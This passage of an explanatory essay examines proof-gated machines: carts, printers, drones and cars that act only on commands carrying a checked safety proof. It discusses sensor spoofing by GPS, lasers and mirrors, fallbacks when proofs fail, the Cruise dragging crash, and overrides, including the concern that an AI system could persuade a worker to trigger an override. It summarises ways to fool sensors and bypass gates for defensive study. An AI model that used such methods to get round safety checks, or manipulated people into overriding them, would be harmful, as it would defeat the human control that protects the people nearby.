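A proof gate would not avoid the trouble with gun parts, because somebody would still have to write down what the proof must show. Suppose a printer's specification forbade any object with a straight channel between 5 and 13 millimetres wide and more than 5 centimetres long, which would rule out most gun barrels. A program could easily prove that a given file contained no such channel. Even with correct proofs, the printer would refuse pen barrels and hose fittings but still print conversion devices, which have no barrel.

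The other option is a list of approved designs, as in Omohundro's version of the DNA synthesizer. That might suit a factory that prints the same 200 spare parts all year. A hobbyist would lose most of the reason to own a printer, which is to make things nobody has made before.

Whoever writes the rule also gains a good deal of power over the machine. For banknotes, that is a group of central banks that works in secret, and few people seem to mind because so many share its interest in preventing counterfeiting. DJI drew its own map of American airspace until it decided that this wasn't its job. California's ban depends on ASTM acting first, so an organisation that voters don't elect can stop the ban by doing nothing. A company that sells proof-gated machines would also have to settle who writes its safety specification, and people probably won't accept leaving that to the engineers once the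 rule concerns more than walls and braking distances.

Users need a way to get false refusals overturned. DJI had an unlocking process, and New York will have written requests to the attorney general, who must check two licences before a sale. These procedures bring back the human decision that the system was meant to remove, and each gives attackers something else to try to deceive. A proof gate would need a similar procedure for harmless commands that lack a proof, unless its owner can accept occasional refusals, which are bearable for a warehouse cart but much less so for a rescue drone.

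Printers that people already own limit what any such rule can do at first. Neither state's law requires owners to replace or modify them. The final text of California's law has no clause exempting existing machines, although Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, describes them as exempt. It forbids selling any printer without the technology once the ban starts, which on a plain reading includes second-hand printers. The June version protected private resale, but the legislature dropped that part. Decker puts the number of 3D printers in the world at over 3 million, and a well-kept one can last for years, so machines without any check would remain common long after a ban.

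Updates can reach old machines much faster, as they did with DJI's drones, but they can remove restrictions as well as add them. DJI closed central Washington to its drones with one update and opened the closed zones across the country with another. If the maker of a proof-gated device can change its specification remotely, it can loosen the device's limits whenever it chooses.

Whether the owner consents to the check may matter more than any of this. The owner of a warehouse cart wants it not to hit the wall, so anyone who disables the gate is acting against the owner's interests. A printer that refuses gun parts protects other people from its owner, who has the machine at home and the tools and time to modify it. How well a device can resist its owner depends partly on where the check is located and partly on how many owners want to remove it. A printer that keeps refusing pen barrels will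 give many harmless people a reason to try.

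## What happens when the sensor readings are wrong?

False sensor readings can make a proof-gated device do something dangerous even if nobody has opened it or changed its software. The proof that comes with a command shows only that the command is safe if the cart is where the state estimate puts it and the model is right. The proof checker can confirm every step of the proof, but it can't confirm that those two assumptions are true.

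In the braking example, the cart is moving at 2 m/s and the controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, which needs 1.3075 metres of clear floor. The scanner reports 1.50 metres, so the controller sends a valid proof and the drive executes the command. But the wall is 1.00 metre away. After the cycle, the cart is moving at 2.1 m/s and has 0.795 metres left. The scanner now reports 1.295 metres, which isn't enough for another cycle at that speed, so the drive brakes. Stopping takes 1.1025 metres, so the cart hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s, even though every part except the scanner worked as designed.

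A hostile controller that exploited the error could do slightly more damage. When the cart touches the wall, the scanner still reports half a metre, so the drive allows any speed from which the cart could stop in that distance, up to √(2 × 2 × 0.5), or about 1.4 m/s. In general, if a reading is too long by e and the cart's braking deceleration is b, the impact speed can reach √(2be), so the gate still limits the harm when the error is small. If the scanner misses the wall completely, only the cart's top speed limits the impact speed.

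### Noise, faults and tampering

Noise is the easiest cause of wrong readings to deal with. Suppose the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and every proof allows for an error of 5 centimetres. About one reading in 3.5 million will be more than 5 centimetres too long. At ten readings a second, that happens in about one eight-hour shift in 12. Allowing for 6 centimetres reduces this to about one shift in 3,500.

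A fault can produce an error of any size. A knock might tilt the scanner so that its beam passes over a pallet and it measures the distance to the far wall instead. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after one faulty sensor on each plane gave a false angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight software reacted by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Each plane had a second sensor of the same type, but the software didn't compare the two.

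Somebody with access to the device's wiring or software can also alter the readings on their way from the sensor to the drive, or replace them with real readings recorded earlier. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes an attack that feeds old scans into a car's internal network, which may make the car brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, replayed recorded normal readings to a plant's monitoring system while it damaged the plant's centrifuges. If the sensor digitally signs each reading together with the time, the drive can reject altered and outdated readings.

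Signatures don't help when somebody tampers with the light, sound or radio signals that reach the sensor, because the sensor puts a valid signature on whatever it measures.

#### False satellite signals

Civilian GPS signals are weak and usually carry no authentication, so a transmitter that sends stronger counterfeit signals can make every receiver in the area calculate a false position. This is called spoofing. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and stayed stuck for more than five weeks.

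Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed the positions that over 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them. One was where the *Antonia* later ran aground, and spoofing was already under way there in January 2025. Most of the clearest cases are near conflicts, but Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe interference that affected ships approaching the Port of Long Beach one night in January 2026.

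Proof-gated steering would not protect a ship whose receiver reported the wrong position. The ship's controller could correctly prove that the course stayed in deep water from the reported position, even if the same course from the true position led into shallow water.

#### Lasers and mirrors

LiDAR is open to similar attacks. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, fired lasers from the roadside at a small moving vehicle up to 50 metres away. The vehicle worked out its position by matching LiDAR scans of its surroundings. The attack either erased part of each scan or added a wall that didn't exist. It caused errors of between 2.8 and 8.4 metres in the position estimates of three widely used programs. On a local road, a car only has to drift 0.29 metres to touch the lane line.

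The conditions favoured the attackers. The vehicle used only LiDAR, and the attackers knew its route beforehand and had chosen the most vulnerable spot. In simulations, the error stayed under a metre where useful landmarks were spread over many directions. Still, the test used a real vehicle outdoors, and the attackers didn't need to know which program it used.

A mirror can falsify a scan without a laser attack. Suppose a tilted mirror stands 5 metres in front of a car and deflects the scanner's pulse sideways to a building 30 metres from the mirror. The pulse returns along the same path, so the scanner reports a point 35 metres straight ahead. The mirror and anything behind it disappear from the scan. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) showed in physical experiments that mirrors can add objects to a scan or remove them, disrupting object detection in Autoware, an open-source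 driving system. The density check on MIT's model car would stop the car if a laser attack erased points, but it could miss a mirror, which fills the gap with long readings.

Sound can also mislead a device, since the right tone can alter the readings of the small motion sensors that drones use to balance.

### Allowing for error in the proof

If engineers know that the scanner is never off by more than 0.5 metres, the drive can require a proof that covers every distance the reading allows. When the reading is 1.50 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 1.00 to 2.00 metres. The shortest distance is the hardest to prove safe, so the drive can subtract 0.5 metres from the reading and check that case. The command that caused the crash needs 1.3075 metres, but only 1.00 is certain, so the drive refuses it.

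*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a machine-checked proof of this rule for robots among moving obstacles. If the robot's position may be wrong by up to Δ, it may choose a new path only if the measured distance is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + Δ + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V))

where V is the obstacle's top speed. With V and Δ at zero, this gives the cart's 1.3075 metres. The uncertainty adds exactly Δ, no more.

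An error in the measured speed adds more to the stopping distance than one might expect, because that distance depends on the square of the speed. If the cart may be moving at 2.1 m/s when its sensor reports 2.0, it needs 1.425 metres of room to accelerate safely, about 12 centimetres more than if the reading were exact.

#### What a wider bound costs

A wider error bound makes the drive block more safe commands. With a bound of 0.5 metres and an exact scanner reading, the drive does not let the cart accelerate between 1.31 and 1.81 metres from the wall, although accelerating there is safe. If the scanner reads 0.5 metres short, the drive blocks acceleration out to 2.31 metres.

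| Error the proof allows for | Reading needed to accelerate at 2 m/s | Fastest steady speed with a reading of 1.5 m | Worst impact if the scanner reads 0.5 m too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.31 m | 2.26 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1.41 m | 2.17 m/s | 1.26 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.81 m | 1.81 m/s | none |
| 1 m | 2.31 m | 1.23 m/s | none |

A bound of 0.5 metres reduces the cart's speed by about a fifth here, which a warehouse might accept. It is a bigger problem for close work, because the cart has to stop half a metre short of every shelf. A cart 0.8 metres wide, centred in an aisle 2 metres wide, has 0.6 metres on each side, so with a sideways bound of 0.7 metres it can't enter the aisle.

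*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that loose error bounds compound as software calculates further ahead where a system could be. It also notes that the error often depends on the state, so one bound for all situations is looser than necessary in some of them. If a camera's distance estimate is off by up to 2 percent, the error is up to 20 centimetres at 10 metres but only up to 3 centimetres at 1.5 metres. A single bound covering both distances would have to be 20 centimetres everywhere, including next to the shelf.

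#### Bounds for neural networks

A scanner's data sheet lists its measurement error, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no data sheet. Researchers have developed perception contracts, which are bounds on a network's error wide enough to cover its behaviour and tight enough to prove the whole system safe. They have built these contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing.

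*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract while the system is running to find all the states that could have produced an observation, and then chooses a command for the riskiest of them. Suppose the cart's camera reports 1.50 metres and its contract is that estimates are within 10 percent of the truth. The real distance is between 1.36 and 1.67 metres. At 1.36 metres the cart can still accelerate, so the drive could accept the command.

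Engineers can also prove in advance that a whole controller stays safe despite such errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the perception error always takes its worst value, and checks whether the system stays safe for a fixed length of time.

All of this depends on the bound being right, and a bound estimated from data is only as reliable as the data. A contract may cover only some of the conditions a device might encounter, so one built from sunny images doesn't cover fog. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a statistical test of whether the model still fits the place where the system is working. The test is sensible, but the resulting guarantee is probabilistic and offers little protection against someone who deliberately produces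 unusual images.

### How many bad sensors can a device tolerate?

Error bounds can't protect against a sensor that might report any value, but additional sensors can. If one scanner reports a wall at 1.50 metres and another reports it at 1.00, at least one is wrong, but the drive can't determine which. If a third scanner also reports 1.00, and at most one of the three is faulty, the wall must be at 1.00.

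Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, turned this into a theorem for linear systems, in which the next state and the readings are weighted sums of the current state's values. A device can always recover its true state despite q bad sensors, after T readings from each, exactly when every nonzero difference z between two states satisfies

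|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

The matrix C turns a state into sensor readings, and A (not the cart's acceleration) advances the state by one step. The left side counts the sensors whose readings would at some point differ between the two states. If there are only 2q such sensors, an attacker can corrupt half of them to make one state look like the other, and nobody can tell which half is corrupted.

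*A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the usual summary, that a system can tolerate bad measurements as long as fewer than half are bad. The theorem is stricter, because it counts only the sensors that can tell two possible states apart. If a cart has one scanner and ten wheel-speed sensors, the speed sensors read the same whether the wall is 1.00 metre away or 1.50, so one bad scanner is enough to give the cart a wrong distance.

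The theorem also assumes that the same sensors stay bad throughout, and it doesn't establish how many an attacker can reach. If one of a ship's three GPS receivers breaks, the other two still work, but somebody who spoofs the whole area can fool all three at once. Sensors of different types therefore protect better than copies, provided the software uses them all. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes several ways to cause a collision that work because the LiDAR dominates when the software combines its sensors, so the cameras don't help much.

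#### When the true state remains unclear

A device can still act safely when it has too few sensors to determine its true state. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), Tan, Ong and colleagues calculate every state that would be possible if at most s sensors were bad, and allow only commands that are safe in all of them. There are finitely many such states if the device could still determine its state after losing any s sensors, but there may be infinitely many otherwise.

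With scanner readings of 1.50 and 1.00 metres, the cart could be in either of two states, and the only safe command is to brake. In practice the drive uses the shorter reading. A scanner that overestimates the distance then does no harm, but one that underestimates it stops the cart unnecessarily, so an attacker who can't make the cart crash can still keep it stopped.

The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. With eight readings, one of which may be bad, there are eight sets of seven. With 20 readings, five of which may be bad, there are 15,504 sets of 15.

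#### The drone tests

In 2025 the group tested a version that also allows for bounded noise (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, *Secure Safety Filter*). They flew a drone around a square course with corners 20 centimetres inside the edges of a 6-by-6-metre safe area. They then tampered with one position reading in four ways, by fixing it at 2.5 metres, adding noise, dividing it by four, or adding 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the safe area in every case except added noise. When the researchers switched on the new filter, the drone returned to the area and resumed its course.

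In the last test, the drone also kept further from one edge than it needed to, because one of its possible positions was always 1.5 metres closer to that edge. A wide error bound makes the cart overcautious in the same way.

The attacks were carried out in software, and the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, not data from independent sensors. The tests therefore didn't cover physical attacks or two sensors that constantly disagree by a few centimetres. The guarantee also assumes that every possible state has at least one safe command, which the researchers say is hard to verify. When their filter found no safe command, it ordered the drone to stop moving.

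The group's drone filter uses a simplified linear model. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to general nonlinear systems.

### Does the motion make sense?

A device with few sensors can still compare each reading with the previous ones. At 2 m/s, the cart's distance to a fixed wall should shrink by 20 centimetres each cycle. If each reading can be off by 3 centimetres, the reported decrease can be anything from 14 to 26 centimetres. If the scanner reports 1.00 metre and then 1.50, the readings don't fit the model, and the drive can brake.

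*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the ModelPlex method to generate monitors, with proofs, for machines whose sensors and actuators are inexact. Each monitor checks whether any true state within the error bounds could account for the readings. It always detects a problem slightly late, because the machine has already moved by the time its readings contradict the model, so the fallback needs some spare room.

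Raymaker and colleagues used a similar method to find the spoofed ships. They predicted each ship's next position from its earlier course and speed, and flagged a report if its position was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction or on land, or if the ship appeared to exceed 60 knots. They counted an episode only if at least 70 percent of the reports in a 30-minute window were anomalous. The limits were loose because harmless errors can reach hundreds of metres, but similar checks can still raise false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been ordinary data errors.

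The 5-kilometre limit suits a study of the world's shipping but would be far too loose for steering a ship through a channel. An attacker can also stay within any limit by changing the readings slowly. If the false position drifts away from the true one at 1 knot, the ship is over 5 kilometres off course after three hours, although each report fits the one before. For the cart, a scanner whose readings shrink by 19 centimetres per cycle instead of 20 would pass the test above but be wrong by half a metre after 50 cycles. A constant error from the start is even harder to notice, because the changes between readings are all correct.

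Checks that compare a sensor's reading with a prediction are good at catching clumsy attacks and sudden faults. They work better when the prediction comes from a different sensor. For example, counting wheel turns would reveal a slow drift in the scanner once the drift exceeded the error from wheel slip.

### Perception that certifies its own answer

A device can also misinterpret correct readings. For example, software may look for a pallet by fitting a 3D model of one to the points in a scan. Most such programs start from a guess and improve it step by step, and they can get stuck on a position that fits better than those nearby but is far from the right one.

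Some algorithms can certify that they have found the best-fitting position and haven't got stuck on a worse one. They look for the position with the smallest misfit to the points, then solve an easier version of the problem whose smallest misfit can't be higher than the original's. If the program finds a position with a misfit of 4.0 and the easier problem also gives 4.0, no position fits better and the answer is certified. If the easier problem gives 1.5, a better position may exist, and the program can report that it couldn't certify the answer.

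Yang, Shi and Carlone's *TEASER* (2020) can align two sets of 3D points and certify that the fit is optimal, even when most of the matches between individual points are wrong. This suits a proof gate well because the untrusted controller could do the fitting and send the position with its certificate, and the drive would only have to check the certificate. That would take one piece of perception software out of the trusted base.

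The certificate shows that the position is the best fit to the scanned points, but the points may be false. If a roadside laser adds a fake wall to the scan, the algorithm can still certify the position that best fits that scan.

### Provably valid sensors

Tegmark and Omohundro listed "provably valid sensors" among the open problems in their 2023 paper. They noted that someone might hack a single video camera and alter its stream, and suggested checking several sensors against each other. They also called for a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor information. Eventually, they want to use signatures and checkable proofs to certify the state of a physical system.

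Research on bad sensors supplies part of that framework by establishing exactly how many sensors a device needs, and the drone's filter connects that result to a safety theorem. The theorem still depends on an assumed limit, such as "at most one bad reading". A proof can show that a sensor's circuits follow their design, and a signature can show which sensor produced a reading, but neither can show that the light the sensor detected came from the wall.

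For a cart that works among strangers, it is much safer to assume that at most one of the scanner, the camera and the ultrasonic sensor is badly wrong than to assume that the scanner is right. One mirror or one loose cable is unlikely to cause the same error in all three.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a different approach in the Airlock, the gate for software agents. For facts that the gate can't prove, the parties to a contract appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. This works for a hotel rating, where the parties only need an answer they both accept, but the cart's safety depends on the actual distance to the wall.

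## What should a device do when no valid proof arrives?

The warehouse cart is moving at 2 metres per second and its control cycle is about to end, but the drive has no command with a valid proof. This can happen for several reasons.

| Why there is no valid proof | What the drive receives | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The command is unsafe | A proof that fails, or none | A different command |
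| The command is safe, but the prover failed or ran out of time | A proof that fails, or none | More time, a stored theorem or an easier command |
| The link to the controller is down | Nothing | Repairing the link |
| An attacker is jamming the link or flooding the checker | Nothing, or more requests than it can check | Ignoring or finding the attacker |

A rejected proof shows only that the proof was wrong, not that the command was unsafe. The controller could sometimes prove that the command is unsafe. If the wall is 1.25 metres away, it can prove this about accelerating, which needs 1.3075 metres. Logging these disproofs and any timeouts would help engineers tell whether the controller keeps proposing bad commands or the prover is slow. But the cart has to do something within a tenth of a second, before anyone reads the log, so its response has to be safe whatever the reason no valid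 proof arrived.

### Refusing is also an action

A printer that refuses a job stays idle, but a cart may already be moving when its drive refuses a command. Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 m/s toward a wall 1.5 metres away. If the drive held that speed, the cart would hit the wall after 0.75 seconds. If the drive cut the power and friction slowed the cart at 0.2 m/s², the cart would need 10 metres to stop. If the drive braked at 2 m/s², the cart would stop within 1 metre. Engineers have to choose one of these responses as the fallback and prove it safe in advance, because the device can't wait for a proof that it is allowed to brake.

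Bohrer and colleagues built a small robot that works this way. They warn that assumptions such as working brakes are as critical to safety as the control software.

If the wall is 0.9 metres away when proofs stop arriving, the cart can't brake in time. The proof for every accepted command must therefore show that the cart can still stop in time after carrying it out. Braking then keeps the cart safe whether the link is down for a second or a week.

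A command can also weaken the fallback without bringing the cart closer to the wall. On a ramp that drops 5 centimetres per metre, gravity cancels about a quarter of the braking force, and stopping from 2 m/s takes about 1.3 metres instead of 1.0. A proof for a command to drive onto the ramp has to use the weaker braking. Similarly, a drone whose fallback is to fly home needs a proof that each command leaves enough battery for the trip.

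The Airlock, the proof gate for software agents, applies the same idea to contracts. Its control step waits only if the rules would still hold after one more period of doing nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues require a certificate for this step before a contract can start. A cart's equivalent would be a parking brake that stays on until the drive has a checked proof of its fallback.

### When there is no safe stop

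A warehouse cart can simply stop, because a stationary cart is nearly harmless. An airliner can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a route to a runway it can reach with the fuel on board. A ventilator that stops breathing for a patient can kill within minutes. If its controller sends a new breathing rate without a valid proof, the ventilator should probably keep the old rate and sound an alarm.

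What a car should do depends on where it is when the proofs stop arriving. A car 5 metres long that drives over a railway crossing 10 metres wide at 5 m/s is on the tracks for 3 seconds, so it should enter only with a proved plan for clearing the crossing even if no further proof arrives. The same approach fails for a tunnel 3 kilometres long, because the drive takes 150 seconds at 20 m/s and nobody can prove what the traffic ahead will do for that long. A car that must never stop in a tunnel could never enter one this long. The engineers would have to accept a stop in the tunnel as tolerable, though it is worse than a stop on a quiet street.

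| Fallback | Where it might suit | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the current setting | Ventilator, valve, printer | Nothing gets worse while nothing changes |
| Controlled stop | Warehouse cart | The brakes work, the stopping path is clear, and the device is safe where it stops |
| Last proved plan | Car in traffic | Everyone else stays within the predictions behind the plan |
| Simpler verified controller | Airliner | Sensors and actuators still work, and the simpler controller can cope from the current state |
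| Human takeover | Car with a driver | Somebody is alert, understands the situation and has enough time |
| Emergency override | Cart blocking a fire exit | The person's judgement is better than the specification, and only the right people can use the override |

Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the plane within the 747's limits. This helps if the complex software has a bug, but not if a control surface is broken. Simplex systems rely on a similar backup.

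Handing control to a human is the weakest choice when a proof is missing. Jackson and colleagues consider a handover to a driver problematic because people who watch an automated system gradually lose attention. The driver also needs seconds to get ready, and the automated system can't drive normally in that time if its commands have no valid proofs. The car has to follow a stored plan or start braking, and the driver can take over while it does.

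### Minimum risk manoeuvres

Regulators have written rules for cars whose driver doesn't respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. These cars don't check proofs, and manufacturers demonstrate compliance through inspections and tests.

When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request. After a severe failure of the car or the system, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

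The manoeuvre must bring the car to a standstill unless the driver takes over. The car puts on its hazard lights and should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder for very short periods or after a severe failure. It must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which can mean changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder. If the car can't do that, it stops in its own lane. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can make such lane changes. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

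For events the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation has a rule similar to the cart's braking rule. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event, even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and then needs 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit.

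The British standards body BSI defined a minimal risk condition in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the definition had changed to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Both definitions treat risk as relative and neither requires the car to be safe in that condition, so a car that acts only on proven-safe commands would need a more exact statement of which stopping places are acceptable.

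Driverless cars will probably get their own rules soon. UN News (2026) reported in June on the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The UN notified countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). The rules set out when a car must fall back to a lower-risk condition but don't specify where it must end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance whose examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

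### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the taxi moved to the right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over out of traffic.

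Prosecutors said the car had stopped after running over the woman (Local News Matters, *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car*, 2024). It didn't detect her underneath, and it dragged her more than 20 feet (about 6 metres) while trying to pull over. It came to rest on top of her, and first responders freed her, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

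Cruise designed its cars to pull over after some crashes to reduce danger and disruption, with the response depending on the type of crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*. Pulling over makes sense in most crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane could be hit by another vehicle. In this crash, staying stopped was the best option available, but the fallback made the car move.

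Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that pulling over instead of staying stopped could increase the risk of injury. According to NHTSA, the company paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and filed the recall on 7 November. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that, before it updated the software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so even a fault this rare matters in a large fleet, and ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it.

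A proof gate wouldn't necessarily have prevented the dragging. If it had accepted Cruise's state estimate, in which something had hit the side of the car and the way ahead was clear, a proof that pulling over was safe could have been valid. The gate would have helped only if the specification had required evidence that nobody was under or directly in front of the car. The car probably had no sensor that could supply that evidence, so the gate would have kept it stopped. The rule in Regulation 157 against moving off without manual input would also have kept the car stopped if its first stop had counted as the end of the manoeuvre.

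A collision often means that the state estimate was wrong, so it is risky for a fallback to rely on the same estimate for a complicated manoeuvre. After any unexpected contact, it seems best for a road vehicle to stop and stay stopped until new evidence, or a person, shows that moving is safe. However, some stopped cars will block ambulances or get hit from behind.

Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Honest reports are important for fallbacks because fallbacks run rarely, and engineers may learn about a flaw from a single event. The new UN rules may leave a gap in reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules from an engineering standards body, notes that the UN text requires no report when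 a car reaches its fallback condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when it causes conflicts with other traffic on the way.

### Needless stops

Cruise had the opposite problem a year later. In August 2024 it recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Ordinary cars can also brake unexpectedly. Transport Canada lists a recall of 2023 Ford Escapes whose radar might be misaligned, which could make the cruise control detect an obstacle that wasn't there and stop the car suddenly.

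A missing proof can cause the same kind of stop. Suppose a forklift is following the warehouse cart at 2 m/s, its brakes are as good as the cart's, and its driver takes a second to react. The forklift travels 2 metres before it starts to brake, so it hits the cart if it was following closer than that. The cart has still met its specification, which only forbids touching the wall.

The harm from missing proofs depends on how often proofs fail and for how long. If one in 10,000 commands lacked a proof in time, the cart would refuse about 29 per shift. When the next command has a valid proof, a refusal only slows the cart briefly from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s. If the prover failed for ten cycles in a row, the cart would stop completely. Even a pause can be a problem for a milling machine, because holding the tool still against the metal can leave a mark and ruin the part.

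Engineers can reduce the harm by choosing a gentler fallback where space allows. With 5 metres of clear floor, the cart could slow down at 0.5 m/s² and stop within 4 metres. It would need to brake at full strength only when the remaining distance got close to the limit. A gentle stop gives the forklift driver more time and the prover several more chances to find a proof.

### Attackers who want the device to stop

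Someone who can't forge a proof can still prevent valid ones from arriving. The easiest way may be to jam the radio link, which requires no knowledge of the proof system. A fleet of 200 carts that stops whenever somebody switches on a jammer is a good target for extortion. Stopping can also hurt people if the device is a rescue drone, a pump or a car on a fast road. The attacker may be able to choose when this happens, so the fallback has to be acceptable everywhere the device goes.

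An attacker can also flood the checker with junk proofs. If checking a proof takes 2 milliseconds, 50 junk proofs fill a whole control cycle. The Airlock's control step keeps running during checks, so a flood can't stop it. But the Airlock holds only one request at a time, and each new request replaces the old one and clears its result. This does no harm when the only sender is the agent inside the sandbox, which could block only itself. On a shared warehouse network, an attacker could keep replacing the controller's request before the checker finished with it.

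A drive can defend itself by checking a signature first, which takes far less time than checking a proof, and discarding anything from an unknown sender. That doesn't help against a controller that has the right key and sends junk, or nothing. The owner can make such an attack less rewarding by putting a simpler verified controller on the cart, which drives it slowly to a parking bay when the link fails so that it at least doesn't block an aisle.

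A proof gate turns some attacks that would have caused a crash into attacks that cause a stop. That is a very good trade for a warehouse cart but could be a terrible one for a ventilator, so a ventilator's fallback should work without a communication link or a prover.

### Who may overrule the gate?

Suppose a fire breaks out while the cart is standing in front of an emergency exit. Smoke interferes with the scanner, so no command to move has a valid proof, and the cart stays where it is. People who want an override argue that no specification covers every emergency, and that someone on the spot may know better. Opponents argue that an override lets whoever triggers it run a command without a proof, which the gate was supposed to prevent. That person could be a thief, an impatient worker, or a worker whom an AI system has talked into pressing the button. Omohundro raises this last concern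 about human approvers.

Airliner cockpit doors show how hard it is to decide when a locked device should open. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors that stay locked in flight. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code in case the pilots have collapsed, but a pilot inside can block the code for several minutes in case a hijacker has forced someone to reveal it. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out this way and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Each feature of the door was a reasonable response to some emergency, but the block kept the captain from using the emergency code when he needed it.

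Regulation 157 handles the conflict by setting different rules for different driver controls. A driver who brakes harder than the system always overrides it. A driver can also override it with the accelerator, but not in a way that makes the system break the regulation's requirements. If the system detects that a driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress that input. The detailed rules therefore give the driver slightly less control than the introduction to the United Nations text, according to which the driver can override the system at any time.

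The same distinction applies to the cart. Anyone may press a red button that triggers the fallback, since a prankster could only stop the cart. An override that makes the cart move should be much more restricted. For example, a worker with a key could switch the cart to a second specification that allows it to move without a clear scan, but only at 0.2 m/s and while the worker holds down a button. At that speed it stops within a centimetre. The drive would still check every command, but against the second specification. A hand lever that releases the brakes, so that two people can push the cart away, is simpler and does not let the controller run the motor.

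These limits would be wrong for some machines. A doctor should be able to set a ventilator to almost anything, because the patient may be an exception that the rule writers never considered, and because the doctor can watch the result and correct it.

Any override will probably stay rare only if the gate seldom refuses safe commands. On the Munich test drive, the BMW's verifier raised about two false alarms a minute. A driver who had to overrule it that often would soon do so without checking, even when it was right.

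## Where must the check sit, and how can it be bypassed?

A motor turns whenever current flows through its windings, whether or not a proof came with the command. A proof gate therefore protects people only if every route to the windings goes through it. For the warehouse cart, the route starts at a remote server, which orders the cart to take a pallet to dock 4. A planner on the cart chooses a path. A control computer turns the path into wheel speeds and sends them over a data bus, the shared cable that connects the cart's electronics. The motor drive receives the speeds and regulates the current through its power stage, a set of transistors that switch battery power into the windings.

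Engineers could put the check at any of these points.

| Place of the check | Information available there | Time for each check | What stays unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote server | The whole task and the orders for every other cart | Seconds | The network and everything on the cart |
| Planner | The map, the path and the obstacles | About 100 milliseconds | The control computer, the bus and the drive |
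| Control computer | The state estimate and each wheel command | 1 to 10 milliseconds | The bus and the drive |
| Data bus | The messages on the cable | About 1 millisecond | The drive and any other cable that reaches it |
| Motor drive | Wheel position, speed and current | 0.06 to 0.25 milliseconds | The power stage and the wires to the motor |
| Power stage | Current and voltage | Microseconds | The wires to the motor |

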